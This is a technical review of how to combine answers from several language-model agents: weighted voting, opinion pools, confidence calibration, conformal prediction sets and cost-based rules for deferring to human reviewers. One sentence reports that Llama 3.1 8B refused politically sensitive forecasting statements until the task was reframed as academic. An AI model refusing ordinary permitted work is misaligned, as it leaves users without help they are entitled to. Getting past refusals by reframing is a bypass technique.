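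Suppose agent 1 agrees with each of two other agents on 66% of questions, and those two agree with each other on 58%. If all three do better than chance, agent 1 must be 90% accurate and the other two 70% each. A developer could therefore recover the weights in the opening example without any labelled answers.

The calculation can go badly wrong if agents share errors. If agents 2 and 3 are copies of one model and agree on every question, the same equations give the copies an accuracy of 100% and agent 1 an accuracy of 66%.

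Ai and colleagues use agreement between agents in two ways. They estimate the agents' accuracies from it and use those estimates to calculate the optimal weights. They also use it in a variant of the surprisingly popular rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than expected. They calculate the expected votes from how often the agents' answers have occurred together on other questions, instead of asking for predictions.

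*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) applies a similar principle to a single model, dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark. This helps correct answers that are generally rare, such as The Hague as the seat of the Dutch government, over tempting mistakes like Amsterdam. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, rose by up to 24 points, but the models tested were GPT-2 and Llama 2.

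With several agents, the surprisingly popular rule can penalise good ones for agreeing. In one of Ai and colleagues' examples, two agents are always right and two answer at random. On one question, the first two say yes and the others say no:

| | Actual yes votes | Expected yes votes | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisingly popular | 2 | 2.33 | No |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 2 | 1.67 | Yes |

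The two perfect agents always agree, so their "yes" votes are unsurprising and the original rule chooses "no". The inverse rule calculates the expected votes as if each agent had given the opposite answer, which makes the agreement on "yes" look surprising. With more than two options, it averages over all the answers the agent did not give. Across all the possible votes in this example, the inverse rule is always right, a majority vote with random tie-breaks is right 87.5% of the time, and the original rule is right 75% of the time.

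Ai and colleagues prove that this order holds on average for independent agents that do no worse than chance. They compare the correct answer's expected lead, meaning its votes minus a baseline. A larger expected lead does not guarantee higher accuracy, which depends on how often the correct answer comes first. The inverse rule's advantage over voting also shrinks as the number of options grows.

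They then tested the rules on three tasks. In UltraFeedback, the models judge which of two chatbot replies is better, and in ARMMAN, they predict whether a woman in an Indian maternal health programme will listen to her next automated call. The table gives accuracy in percent for a group of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

| | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.21 | 89.32 | 85.24 |
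| Surprisingly popular | 72.25 | 88.26 | 84.60 |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.08 | 90.10 | 85.49 |
| Inverse surprisingly popular | 73.26 | 90.01 | 85.78 |
| Optimal weights, accuracies estimated from agreement | 73.66 | 90.37 | 85.78 |
| Best single model | 73.14 | 91.02 | 85.32 |

The estimated weights beat majority voting in 47 of 48 cases across 16 groups of models and three tasks, though the gains were small. They also beat it when the groups contained strong and weak models from the same families, which are more likely to share errors. With four agents and two options, many votes end in a 2–2 tie, so some of the gain may come from breaking ties better.

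The largest gain, 14.2 points, came from a mostly weak group on ARMMAN. The weighted vote scored 84.30% there, and it got the same score in all four groups that contained both Phi-4 and GPT-3.5. This suggests that one model, probably Phi-4, had more weight than the rest combined, so its answer always won. That is useful if nobody knows which model is best, but it selects one model's answers rather than combining several.

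### Linear and logarithmic pools

All the rules so far use only the agents' chosen answers. An opinion pool combines their full probability distributions. The linear opinion pool is a weighted average:

*P*(*x*) = *w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ(*x*)

Here *p*ᵢ(*x*) is the probability that agent *i* gives to option *x*, and the weights add up to 1. The logarithmic pool multiplies the probabilities instead, using the weights as exponents:

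*P*(*x*) ∝ *p*₁(*x*)^*w*₁ × … × *p*ₙ(*x*)^*w*ₙ

The symbol ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. With equal weights, the pools give the following results for the three agents in the running example:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear pool | 0.367 | 0.567 | 0.040 | 0.027 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.290 | 0.634 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

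For option A, the linear pool is (0.55 + 0.50 + 0.05)/3 = 0.367. The logarithmic pool takes the cube root of 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.05, which is 0.240, and divides it by the sum of the cube roots for all four options, 0.827, to get 0.290.

Plurality picks A, but both pools pick B because they also use the probabilities each agent assigns. Agents 1 and 2 assign only slightly more probability to A than to B, while agent 3 assigns B 18 times the probability of A.

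This improves the result only if agent 3's confidence reflects its accuracy. If it had given B 0.55 and A 0.40, the linear pool would have favoured A by 0.483 to 0.450. An agent that habitually reports 0.90 can therefore overrule two agents that are more careful, even if it is no more accurate than they are. Giving lower weights to agents with poor records helps, as does calibrating the pool on questions with known answers.

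An agent can move the result of a linear pool by at most its own weight, but a logarithmic pool has no such limit. Suppose three agents have equal weight. Two give answer A a probability of 0.95 and answer B 0.05, while the third gives A 0.00001 and B the rest. The linear pool gives A a probability of 0.633, and the logarithmic pool gives it 0.133. If the third agent gives A zero, A's probability in the logarithmic pool is zero regardless of the other agents.

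*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this veto as an advantage because it lets each agent block outcomes it strongly opposes. For factual questions the veto is risky, since a model may write 0 as shorthand for "very unlikely". A system can avoid this problem by raising any probability below a minimum, such as 0.01, to that minimum before pooling.

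The choice between the pools also depends on the purpose of pooling and on what information the agents have. Dietrich and List, in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. They think logarithmic pooling and plain multiplication, without the fractional exponents, can both be justified as ways of getting closer to the truth, depending on the agents' information. Multiplication suits agents with separate evidence. If two such agents each give an answer 0.80, the combined probability is 0.94, because each agent's evidence adds to the other's. If both rely on the same evidence, it should stay at 0.80.

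Language models seem to fall between these cases. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) combined the confidence of two agents that had debated for one round, using 30 pairs of open models. Adding the agents' log-odds, which is equivalent to multiplying their odds, made the system overconfident, so they multiplied the sum by a discount fitted to labelled data. A discount of 1 would treat the agents as independent, and 0.5 would average their log-odds.

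The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At the median, two agents that each give an answer a probability of 0.80 produce a combined probability of 0.86. The discount roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy without changing the final answers.

### Asking models for probabilities

There are two main ways to get a probability from a model that returns only text. The first is to sample several answers and count them, so that seven As out of ten give A a probability of 0.7. This measures how consistent the model is. Li and Hai found that repeated runs are often nearly identical, so a model can give the same wrong answer ten times, and that answer then gets a probability of 1.

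The second way is to ask the model for a probability. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, told 15 models to think briefly about a statement and end with the word "PROBABILITY" and a number between 0 and 1. At first, Gemini Flash gave no readable number for 88% of statements and Gemini Pro for 66%, but a follow-up request recovered most of them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 22.6% of the statements because they were politically sensitive, but most of those refusals disappeared when Douven described the task as an academic exercise. Only 12 of 3,120 answers were missing in the end. Elahi and colleagues asked for each confidence score three times and averaged the replies, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias.

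Stated confidence can be far too high. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam with prompts that set a heavy penalty for wrong answers. They measured the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence.

| | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points |
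| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 47 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 58 points |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 48 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 84 points |

This is an extreme test because the exam consists of questions that leading models had failed, and the gap should be smaller on ordinary questions. But warnings of likely errors are most useful on hard questions like these, and GPT-4.1 mini's average confidence of 91% would have given almost no warning.

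Overstated confidence can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Elahi and colleagues calibrated each of two agents' stated confidence on labelled data, then combined them. On all five benchmarks, the combined confidence separated right from wrong answers better than the best single agent's confidence did.

### Mean, median and learned pools

Forecasting is a good test of pooling because models cannot have memorised answers that did not exist when they were trained. Douven's statements came from an online prediction market, and the outcomes of 94 of them became known only after every model's training data ended. The measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better.

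| | Brier score | Correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 models | 0.313 | 51.1% |
| Median of 15 models | 0.343 | – |
| Small neural network | 0.264 | 60.6% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57.4% |

The mean beat the median, and the median beat an equally weighted logarithmic pool. One explanation is that the models were overconfident and averaging pulled their forecasts closer to 50%. This is more likely than Douven's suggestion that the mean captures more of the models' information, because the mean was no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.250, better than either the mean or the median.

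The last two rows are learned pools, trained on 160 earlier questions. Their forecasts contained some information about the outcomes, but only logistic regression beat a constant forecast of 50%, and not by much. It gave nine of the 15 models negative weights, so a high probability from one of those models lowered the forecast. The size of a model's weight was related to how different its errors were from the others' and hardly at all to its accuracy. With so few training questions, the individual weights are probably unreliable.

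Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used far more data, with forecasts from 70 models on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. They divided the models into 16 overlapping groups that had answered the same questions. Within each group, they combined pairs of models that were both weaker than the group's best model. The table shows how often a pair did at least as well as the best model and as both of its members.

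| | As good as the group's best model | As good as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Linear pool, learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |
| Logarithmic pool, learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |

Pooling usually improved on both models in a pair, and learned weights helped considerably. These weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also correct forecasts that were generally too high or too low. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with a learned linear pool matched or beat the best model. But Peng and colleagues identified those pairs from the test results, whereas a developer would have to choose a pair in advance. Larger pools added little, as the number of successful groups rose to 12 with three models and returned to 11 with four or five.

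### Learning to combine whole answers

With enough labelled questions, a system can learn from more than votes and probabilities. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a separate program, not a language model, to predict which of three language models' answers was correct. The models each had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The program's inputs included how similar the answers were in meaning, scores for the quality of the reasoning, and each model's stated confidence and past accuracy on that type of question.

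Averaged over four benchmarks, the best version was right 60.3% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a majority vote. A simpler version based on logistic regression reached 58.0%. In tests with another version, removing the measures of similarity lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, and removing confidence and past accuracy lowered it by 3.8, so the system relied on both agreement and the models' track records.

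Two details cast doubt on the exact figures. The best single model scored only 41.8% on the science benchmark, although one of the three models was Llama 3 8B, which scored about 87% on grade-school science questions in the ranked-voting study. Kallem also describes sampling 1,000 questions from TruthfulQA, which has 817 according to Goel. If some questions appeared twice, the system may have trained on some of its test questions.

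The approach also depends heavily on its labels. Kallem warns that it may do worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where agreement between the models may mean something different, and that it needs retraining or adapting whenever one of the models changes. Log-odds weights have the same weakness, but updating them only requires a new count of right and wrong answers.

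## Conformal prediction sets: keeping every plausible answer

The agents' stated probabilities are rough and often too high, so answers with a pooled probability of 0.57, like option B, may not be right 57% of the time. We can check the pooled probabilities on questions with known answers. If correct answers sometimes get only 0.30, a cautious system should keep every option that reaches 0.30.

Conformal prediction gives each question a prediction set, a list of candidate answers, and guarantees that the sets contain the correct answer on at least a chosen share of questions. That share is 1 − α, so α = 0.10 means a set coverage of at least 90%. The guarantee holds even when the agents are poor, but the sets are larger.

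### Setting the threshold

The simplest version is split conformal prediction. It needs a calibration set, made up of questions with known answers that the developer did not use to build or tune the system. It works as follows:

1. Run the agents on each of the *n* calibration questions and pool their probabilities.
2. Score each question as 1 minus the pooled probability of its correct answer. A high score means that the agents jointly considered the correct answer unlikely.
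3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, score every option in the same way and keep those that score no higher than the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions, the 18th smallest score is 0.50 and the 19th is 0.70. With α = 0.10, the threshold is the score at position 20 × 0.90 = 18, which is 0.50. With α = 0.05, it is the score at position 19, which is 0.70. The table applies both thresholds to the linear pool from the running example.

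| Option | Pooled probability | Score | α = 0.10 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.367 | 0.633 | Drop | Keep |
| B | 0.567 | 0.433 | Keep | Keep |
| C | 0.040 | 0.960 | Drop | Drop |
| D | 0.027 | 0.973 | Drop | Drop |

At α = 0.10 the prediction set is {B}, so a system that answers only when the set has one member answers B. At α = 0.05 the set is {A, B}, and the system defers. The agents' outputs are the same in both cases, and only the tolerance for missing the correct answer has changed.

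A set can also be empty. If the pool had split 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, no option would have reached the 0.50 needed at α = 0.10.

A target of 95% (α = 0.05) requires at least 19 calibration questions. With 19 questions and α = 0.04, the method would require a 20th score, which doesn't exist, so it would have to keep every option. A target of 99% requires at least 99 calibration questions.

### Why the guarantee holds

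If we knew the new question's correct answer, we could score it like the others and would have 20 scores. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20.

At α = 0.10, the set contains the correct answer if the new score is no higher than the 18th smallest calibration score. This happens when the new score is among the lowest 18 of all 20 scores, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. At α = 0.05, the probability is 19/20. Ties can only raise these probabilities. Without ties, coverage is at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1), so it is close to the target when the calibration set is large.

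*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves this for any model and any way of scoring the options. The proof does not require the agents to be accurate, well calibrated or independent. If the agents share a misconception, some correct answers in the calibration set will have low pooled probabilities, which raises the threshold and lengthens the lists. The conformal threshold therefore accounts for correlated errors without the developer having to estimate the correlations, as they would when choosing a *k*-of-*n* rule.

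Coverage alone does not make the sets useful. If the scores were random numbers, the sets would still contain the correct answer 95% of the time at α = 0.05, but they would also contain about 95% of the wrong options. Angelopoulos and his co-authors therefore call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and any particular set may be unrepresentative. With 19 calibration questions and α = 0.10, a threshold's actual coverage has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points around 90%. With 500 questions and α = 0.05, the standard deviation is about one point.

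The scores can also be computed without probabilities. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) asks one model the same question several times, ranks its answers by frequency, and uses the rank of the correct answer as the score. If the most common answer is correct on 90 of 99 calibration questions, a list containing only that answer has a coverage of at least 90/100. This measure, which is close to the ordinary accuracy of the most common answer, was 94.6% for GPT-4.1 on grade-school mathematics and 66.5% for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano on MMLU. A longer list can reach a higher coverage target only if the correct answer appears among the samples, and a model that keeps making the same error may never produce it.

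### Calibrating the pool or merging the agents' sets

A system could instead calibrate each agent separately and merge the resulting sets. In the simplest scheme, an option stays if more than half of the agents' sets contain it.

Let *M* be the share of the agents' sets that miss the correct answer. Each set misses it with probability at most α, so the expected value of *M* is at most α. The merged set can miss the correct answer only if *M* is at least ½, and Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be that far above its average:

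P(*M* ≥ ½) ≤ E[*M*] / ½ ≤ 2α

The merged set therefore contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − 2α, however the agents' errors are related. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024), in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote*, give a slightly better bound for odd numbers of agents. With three agents, the merged set misses the correct answer with probability at most 1.5α.

What happens in practice depends on how the misses overlap. Suppose three agents' sets each miss the correct answer on 5% of questions:

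| How the misses overlap | Merged set misses |
|---|---|
| Independently | 0.7% |
| All three always miss together | 5.0% |
| Exactly two miss whenever any does | 7.5% |

Gasparin and Ramdas usually found coverage near or above the original target. In a simulation with 20 statistical models and a 95% target, the merged sets covered 97% of outcomes. They also merged four methods that predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, and coverage was 95.1%. But the merged intervals were 29.5 points wide on average, while those from one of the four methods, a random forest, were 13.3 points wide and covered 94.9%. When one member is much better than the rest, giving every member an equal vote can make the merged intervals wider than that member's own.

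Two methods recover the full 1 − α coverage. The first randomises the number of votes an option needs. With three agents, the system would choose with equal probability whether to keep options that appear in at least one set, at least two sets or all three. Gasparin and Ramdas recommend randomised rules for automated systems but not where people could rerun them until they like the result. The second method recalibrates after merging. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a way to adjust the confidence level of all the agents' sets until the merged sets miss few enough correct answers on a fresh batch of labelled questions.

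Calibrating the pool is simpler if the developer has labelled questions that all the agents have answered. In the conference version of *From Debate to Decision*, Wang and colleagues argue for calibrating the output of the whole pipeline rather than each agent. This gives the full 1 − α coverage with a single threshold and uses the strength of each agent's preferences, whereas merging sets treats those preferences more like votes. If every agent in the running example kept the options it gave at least 0.45, the sets would be {A}, {A} and {B}, and the merged set would be {A}, but the calibrated pool gave {B} at α = 0.10.

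Separate calibration has an advantage if agent 3 is often confidently wrong. Its own threshold would then be loose and its lists long, so they would exclude few of the other agents' answers. An equally weighted pool would still give its 0.90 the same weight as the other agents' probabilities. Merging is also the only option when the system receives just the sets, for example because the agents belong to organisations that cannot share their data.

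Score-based merging combines the agents' scores before setting a threshold. Calibrating a linear pool is a simple case of this, because 1 minus the average probability equals the average of the agents' scores. *Weighted Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Classification* (2024) looks for weights that make the sets smaller. *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles* (2024) treats the scores as a vector and learns from data how to combine them, because a fixed sum does not adjust when some models are less certain than others.

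*Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) divides the permitted error among several sets and keeps only the options that appear in all of them. If three sets miss the correct answer at most 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, their intersection misses it at most 6% of the time. With all these methods, tuning the combination on the calibration questions can weaken the guarantee, so the tuning needs separate data or a correction.

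### Conformal Social Choice

Wang and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to their debating ensemble of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B and called the result Conformal Social Choice. The system averaged the agents' probabilities with equal weights and calibrated the average, both after the initial answers and after each of three revisions.

The system acts when the prediction set contains a single answer and passes all other questions to a person. A full debate takes 12 model calls per question, while calibration adds very little computation.

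The main test used 8,312 ten-option questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. The researchers used half of each subject's questions for calibration and half for testing, and set a separate threshold for each subject and round. They also used two four-option benchmarks, LogiQA (8,678 questions on logical reasoning) and GPQA Extended (546 graduate-level science questions), and set aside half of each for calibration.

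Set coverage was close to the target. At α = 0.05, it ranged from 93.0% to 97.6% across all benchmarks and rounds. When the researchers repeated the random split of MMLU-Pro 20 times, average coverage was between 94.4% and 95.6%. Coverage on individual splits varied by 1.0 to 1.7 points, about as much as theory predicts for samples of this size.

The sets varied much more in size, averaging 1.01 options in mathematics and 6.91 in law after the last round at α = 0.05. Giving more weight to agents with more concentrated probabilities changed the average set size by only 0.06.

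### Catching wrong consensus

Debate ended in wrong consensus on 23.9% of the MMLU-Pro questions on which the agents initially disagreed. Including the questions on which they agreed on a wrong answer from the start, the agents were in wrong consensus on 586 of the 4,158 test questions after the last round, and in correct consensus on 3,434. A rule that stops when the agents agree cannot distinguish the wrong consensuses from the correct ones.

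In the table, the columns on answered questions describe a system that debates until the prediction set has one member and then acts. Their accuracy figures exclude the few questions answered in the last round. The columns on flagged consensus show how often the final set had several members even though all the agents favoured the same answer. All figures are for α = 0.05.

| | Disputes ending in wrong consensus | Questions answered | Accuracy when answered | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
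|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.1% | 98.2% | 94.6% | 11.4% | 0.6% |
| Physics | 16.0% | 87.2% | 95.7% | 70.7% | 8.4% |
| Chemistry | 19.1% | 78.8% | 96.8% | 82.5% | 18.8% |
| Economics | 25.9% | 73.9% | 93.9% | 62.0% | 26.5% |
| Psychology | 33.3% | 54.1% | 94.7% | 91.2% | 43.3% |
| Engineering | 24.0% | 52.6% | 95.5% | 88.0% | 41.1% |
| Health | 31.7% | 34.2% | 93.0% | 88.1% | 69.3% |
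| Law | 34.8% | 6.2% | 90.0% | 97.5% | 95.9% |
| LogiQA | 35.1% | 25.7% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 74.2% |
| GPQA Extended | 28.9% | 35.2% | 91.7% | 87.3% | 61.6% |

Across the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, the final set had several members for 81.9% of wrong consensuses and 31.9% of correct ones. Flagging answers with such sets is useful because only about 4.3% of the unflagged unanimous answers were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous answers. However, the method also flagged more than two correct consensuses for every wrong one.

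The overall figures combine subjects with very different results. In law, the method flagged 97.5% of wrong consensuses and 95.9% of correct ones, so a flag was almost no help in telling wrong answers from right ones. Sending every law question to a person would have caught all the wrong consensuses in that subject. Law also accounts for a third of the wrong consensuses that the method flagged. Excluding it lowers the overall rates to 75.9% of wrong consensuses and 24.8% of correct ones, which is still a clear separation.

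The thresholds help explain what happened. In the last round, a law option needed a pooled probability of only 0.003 to stay on the list. With three equally weighted agents, an option reaches that level if one agent gives it 0.01 and the others give it 0. An agent writing 0.01 instead of 0 for an option it had rejected could therefore change whether the system acted.

Mathematics has the opposite problem, with the method flagging only 4 of the 35 wrong consensuses. The agents' final answer was right on about 94% of questions, so lists with one option almost met the 95% target, and few needed a second. How often the system defers therefore depends heavily on how far the agents' accuracy falls below the coverage target. To get fewer errors in mathematics, a developer would have to choose a smaller α.

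The conference abstract also reports a ratio of 240 to 1, which compares the 480 wrong consensuses that the method flagged with two questions on which the set contained a single wrong answer although the agents had not all agreed on it. The ratio is a poor measure of the trade-off because it leaves out the 106 wrong consensuses the method did not flag and the roughly 1,100 correct ones it did.

### Comparison with simple thresholds

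Other methods can also detect when agents are unsure. Wang and colleagues compared conformal prediction with rules that use the same pooled probabilities but defer when a single number crosses a cut-off, such as the highest pooled probability or the entropy (how widely the probability is spread over the options). For two of these rules, they tuned the cut-off to reach 95% accuracy on the calibration questions the system answered.

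| Rule for deferring | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set has several members | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Highest probability is below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Highest probability is below a tuned cut-off | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy is above a tuned cut-off | 80.0% | 35.1% |

The fixed cut-off of 0.95 needs no labelled questions. The conformal method flagged 15 more wrong consensuses than the cut-off did, but also about 175 more correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how valuable a person's time is.

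The best rule also varied by subject. In mathematics, the fixed cut-off flagged 60.0% of wrong consensuses and 6.3% of correct ones, while the conformal method flagged only 11.4% of wrong ones. In chemistry, the conformal method flagged 82.5% of wrong consensuses, compared with 66.7% for the tuned cut-off on the highest probability, but it also flagged three times as many correct ones.

These similarities are unsurprising because the conformal rule is itself a pair of cut-offs. The system acts if the leading option reaches the required probability and the runner-up does not. When the required probability is very low, as in law, the leading option always reaches it, so the decision depends only on the runner-up.

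Wang and colleagues accept that simple thresholds detect wrong consensus about as well as conformal prediction sets. They see the list itself as the distinctive benefit, because it shows the person who receives a deferred question which answers remain plausible, with known coverage. This seems right in principle, but the lists were often long. They averaged about seven of the ten options in law and three of the four on LogiQA. The experiments did not involve human reviewers, so they do not show whether the lists save time or improve decisions.

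### Higher accuracy through selection

The largest reported gain in accuracy is in law, where the system correctly answered 27 of the 30 questions it answered before the last round (90.0%), compared with 67.9% for consensus stopping. With only 30 questions, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. Consensus stopping answered most of the 551 law questions, including the hard ones.

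Conformal prediction raises accuracy by choosing which questions to answer, as Wang and colleagues state, and leaves the agents' answers unchanged. Across the eight MMLU-Pro subjects, their results add up to a system that answered about 63% of questions and got 5.2% of those wrong, for a wrong-action rate of 3.3% of all questions. If it had answered every question after the last round, about 16% of its answers would have been wrong.

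That is a real improvement if operators can review more than a third of the questions. But any rule that picks out relatively easy questions will raise accuracy on the questions it answers. Consensus stopping answers nearly everything, so comparing the conformal rule with it cannot show that the conformal rule picks questions better than another rule would. The comparison with simple thresholds is more informative, and the differences there were small.

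Changing α adjusts this trade-off. On law questions, raising α from 0.05 to 0.10 shortened the average list from 6.9 options to 3.9. The system answered 115 questions instead of 34, but the number it got wrong rose from 4 to 19.

### What the guarantee leaves out

One-member sets can be wrong more than 5% of the time even when set coverage is 95%. Suppose a system gives 20 of 100 questions a one-member set, 4 of which are wrong, and lists every option for the other 80. Its set coverage is 96%, but it is wrong on 20% of the questions for which it gives a single answer.

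*From Debate to Decision* is clear about this, but a companion essay, *Why Consensus Is Not Correctness in Multi-Agent AI*, is not. It says the probability of being wrong when the system chooses to act is "bounded". The guarantee actually bounds the wrong-action rate. A wrong one-member set always misses the correct answer, so this rate is at most α if the system looks at the sets in one round chosen in advance. The error rate among answered questions can be as high as α divided by the answer rate. With α = 0.05, that is 5.1% for a system that answers 98% of questions, but 81% for one that answers 6.2%.

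Coverage can also differ between subgroups. If 80 of 100 questions are easy and have 98% coverage, and the other 20 are hard and have 83%, overall coverage is still 95%. This study calibrates each subject separately, so the guarantee applies to law as a whole but not to contract law or to unusually difficult questions. A guarantee for a smaller group would need calibration questions from that group.

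Selecting cases after calibration creates the same problem. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage can fall below the target among cases selected because the model's prediction looks interesting. They address this by setting the threshold using only calibration cases that the same rule would select. A developer worried about wrong consensus could therefore calibrate only on questions on which all the agents agree, which would give a coverage guarantee for such questions. The new sets might be larger, however, so many of those questions would still go to a person.

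The guarantee also fails if new questions differ systematically from the calibration questions. It may fail, for example, if a threshold calibrated on one year's exam is used on the next year's, or if one of the models or the prompt changes. Collecting new labels only from questions that the system deferred would also be a mistake, because those questions are harder than average.

Coverage can fall short even when the questions are split at random, as happened in one of Wang and colleagues' own tests. They replaced Qwen-3 32B with Amazon Nova Pro and repeated the procedure on five subjects. In physics, coverage was between 90.5% and 92.6%, against a target of 95%. With about 650 questions in each half, a shortfall of around 1.2 points would be ordinary, so chance by itself is unlikely to explain the lowest figure. The choice of models cannot explain it, since the theorem holds for any models.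 An undetected difference between the two halves may be responsible.

Finally, the guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance. The system in the experiments instead stopped at the first round in which the set had one member, which gives it several chances to reach a wrong one. Adding up the MMLU-Pro results by round shows that the answers it gave later were less accurate:

| Round in which the set first had one member | Questions | Correct |
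|---|---|---|
| Initial answers | 1,661 | 96.9% |
| First revision | 739 | 93.0% |
| Second revision | 164 | 86.0% |
| Third revision | 70 | 82.9% |

Part of this decline is expected, because the easy questions are settled first, but it still matters when deciding how long to run a debate. Stopping after the initial answers would have settled 40% of the questions with an error of about 3%, whereas the 70 questions settled in the last round had an error of 17%.

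A crude correction for stopping early is to divide α between the rounds. With four rounds and a total α of 0.05, each round would get 0.0125. Wang and colleagues also tested a similar value, 0.01, and the method became almost useless. On law questions, the average list after the last round contained 9.2 of the ten options, and the system answered none of the questions.

Debate made the lists longer at this level in all eight subjects. When the agents converge on a wrong answer, the probability they give the correct one falls towards zero. At α = 0.05, the lists can omit the correct answer in most of these cases, but at α = 0.01 they must include it in nearly all of them, so they keep options that the agents have almost ruled out. Bounds that allow stopping at any round can be less wasteful than dividing α equally, but they cannot recover information lost from the agents' probabilities.

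## Rules for answering or deferring

Conformal Social Choice answers when its list has one member, whatever a mistake would cost. Another approach starts from the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 units, a review by a person costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the system's answer is right with probability *p*, answering costs 20(1 − *p*) on average. Answering is no more expensive than a review when

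20(1 − *p*) ≤ 1, which means *p* ≥ 0.95

In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied when character-recognition machines should reject an unclear character. The number of approvals in the *k*-of-*n* rules came from the same comparison of costs.

In the running example, the linear pool gives B a probability of 0.567. The expected loss from answering B is 20 × 0.433 = 8.7 units, so the system should defer. If the loss from a wrong answer were only twice the loss from a review, the threshold would be 0.50 and the system should answer.

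The rule requires probabilities that match how often answers are correct. If they are five percentage points too high, an answer with a stated probability of 0.95 is right 90% of the time, and its expected loss is 2 units, twice the loss assigned to a review.

### Reviewers who err or run out of time

This version of the rule assumes the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability *r*, the expected loss from deferring is 1 + 20*r*, and the system should answer when *p* ≥ 0.95 − *r*. If the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.85. Questions that are hard for models are often hard for people too. If a reviewer gets only 60% of a type of question right, the threshold for that type is 0.55, so a system that is 70% sure should answer.

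Limited review time also lowers the threshold. Suppose 300 of a day's 1,000 questions fall below 0.95, but a perfect reviewer has time for only 100. The system should send the 100 with the lowest probabilities. If the highest probability among these is 0.70, that becomes the working threshold. Reviewing that question avoids an expected cost of 20 × 0.30 = 6 units, so one more review would save nearly 6 units, far more than the 1 unit it costs.

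If the reviewer's accuracy varies, the system should instead send the questions on which the reviewer is most likely to improve on the system's answer. These might not include the hardest questions, which the reviewer could also get wrong.

### Do models apply the costs themselves?

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same threshold and test how language models choose between acting and escalating. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled. The prompt included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated to a person.

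The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. GPT-5 mini's threshold was 53%, so it behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review. Llama 4 Maverick's was 92%, which implies that an error costs about 12 times as much. Two models had thresholds above 100%. The prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong, but a developer who swapped one model for another could greatly change the escalation rate without meaning to. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones from the same family.

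In a second test, the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a review, so the right threshold for answering was 75%. The table shows how often two of the models chose the option with the lower expected penalty.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, minimal or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

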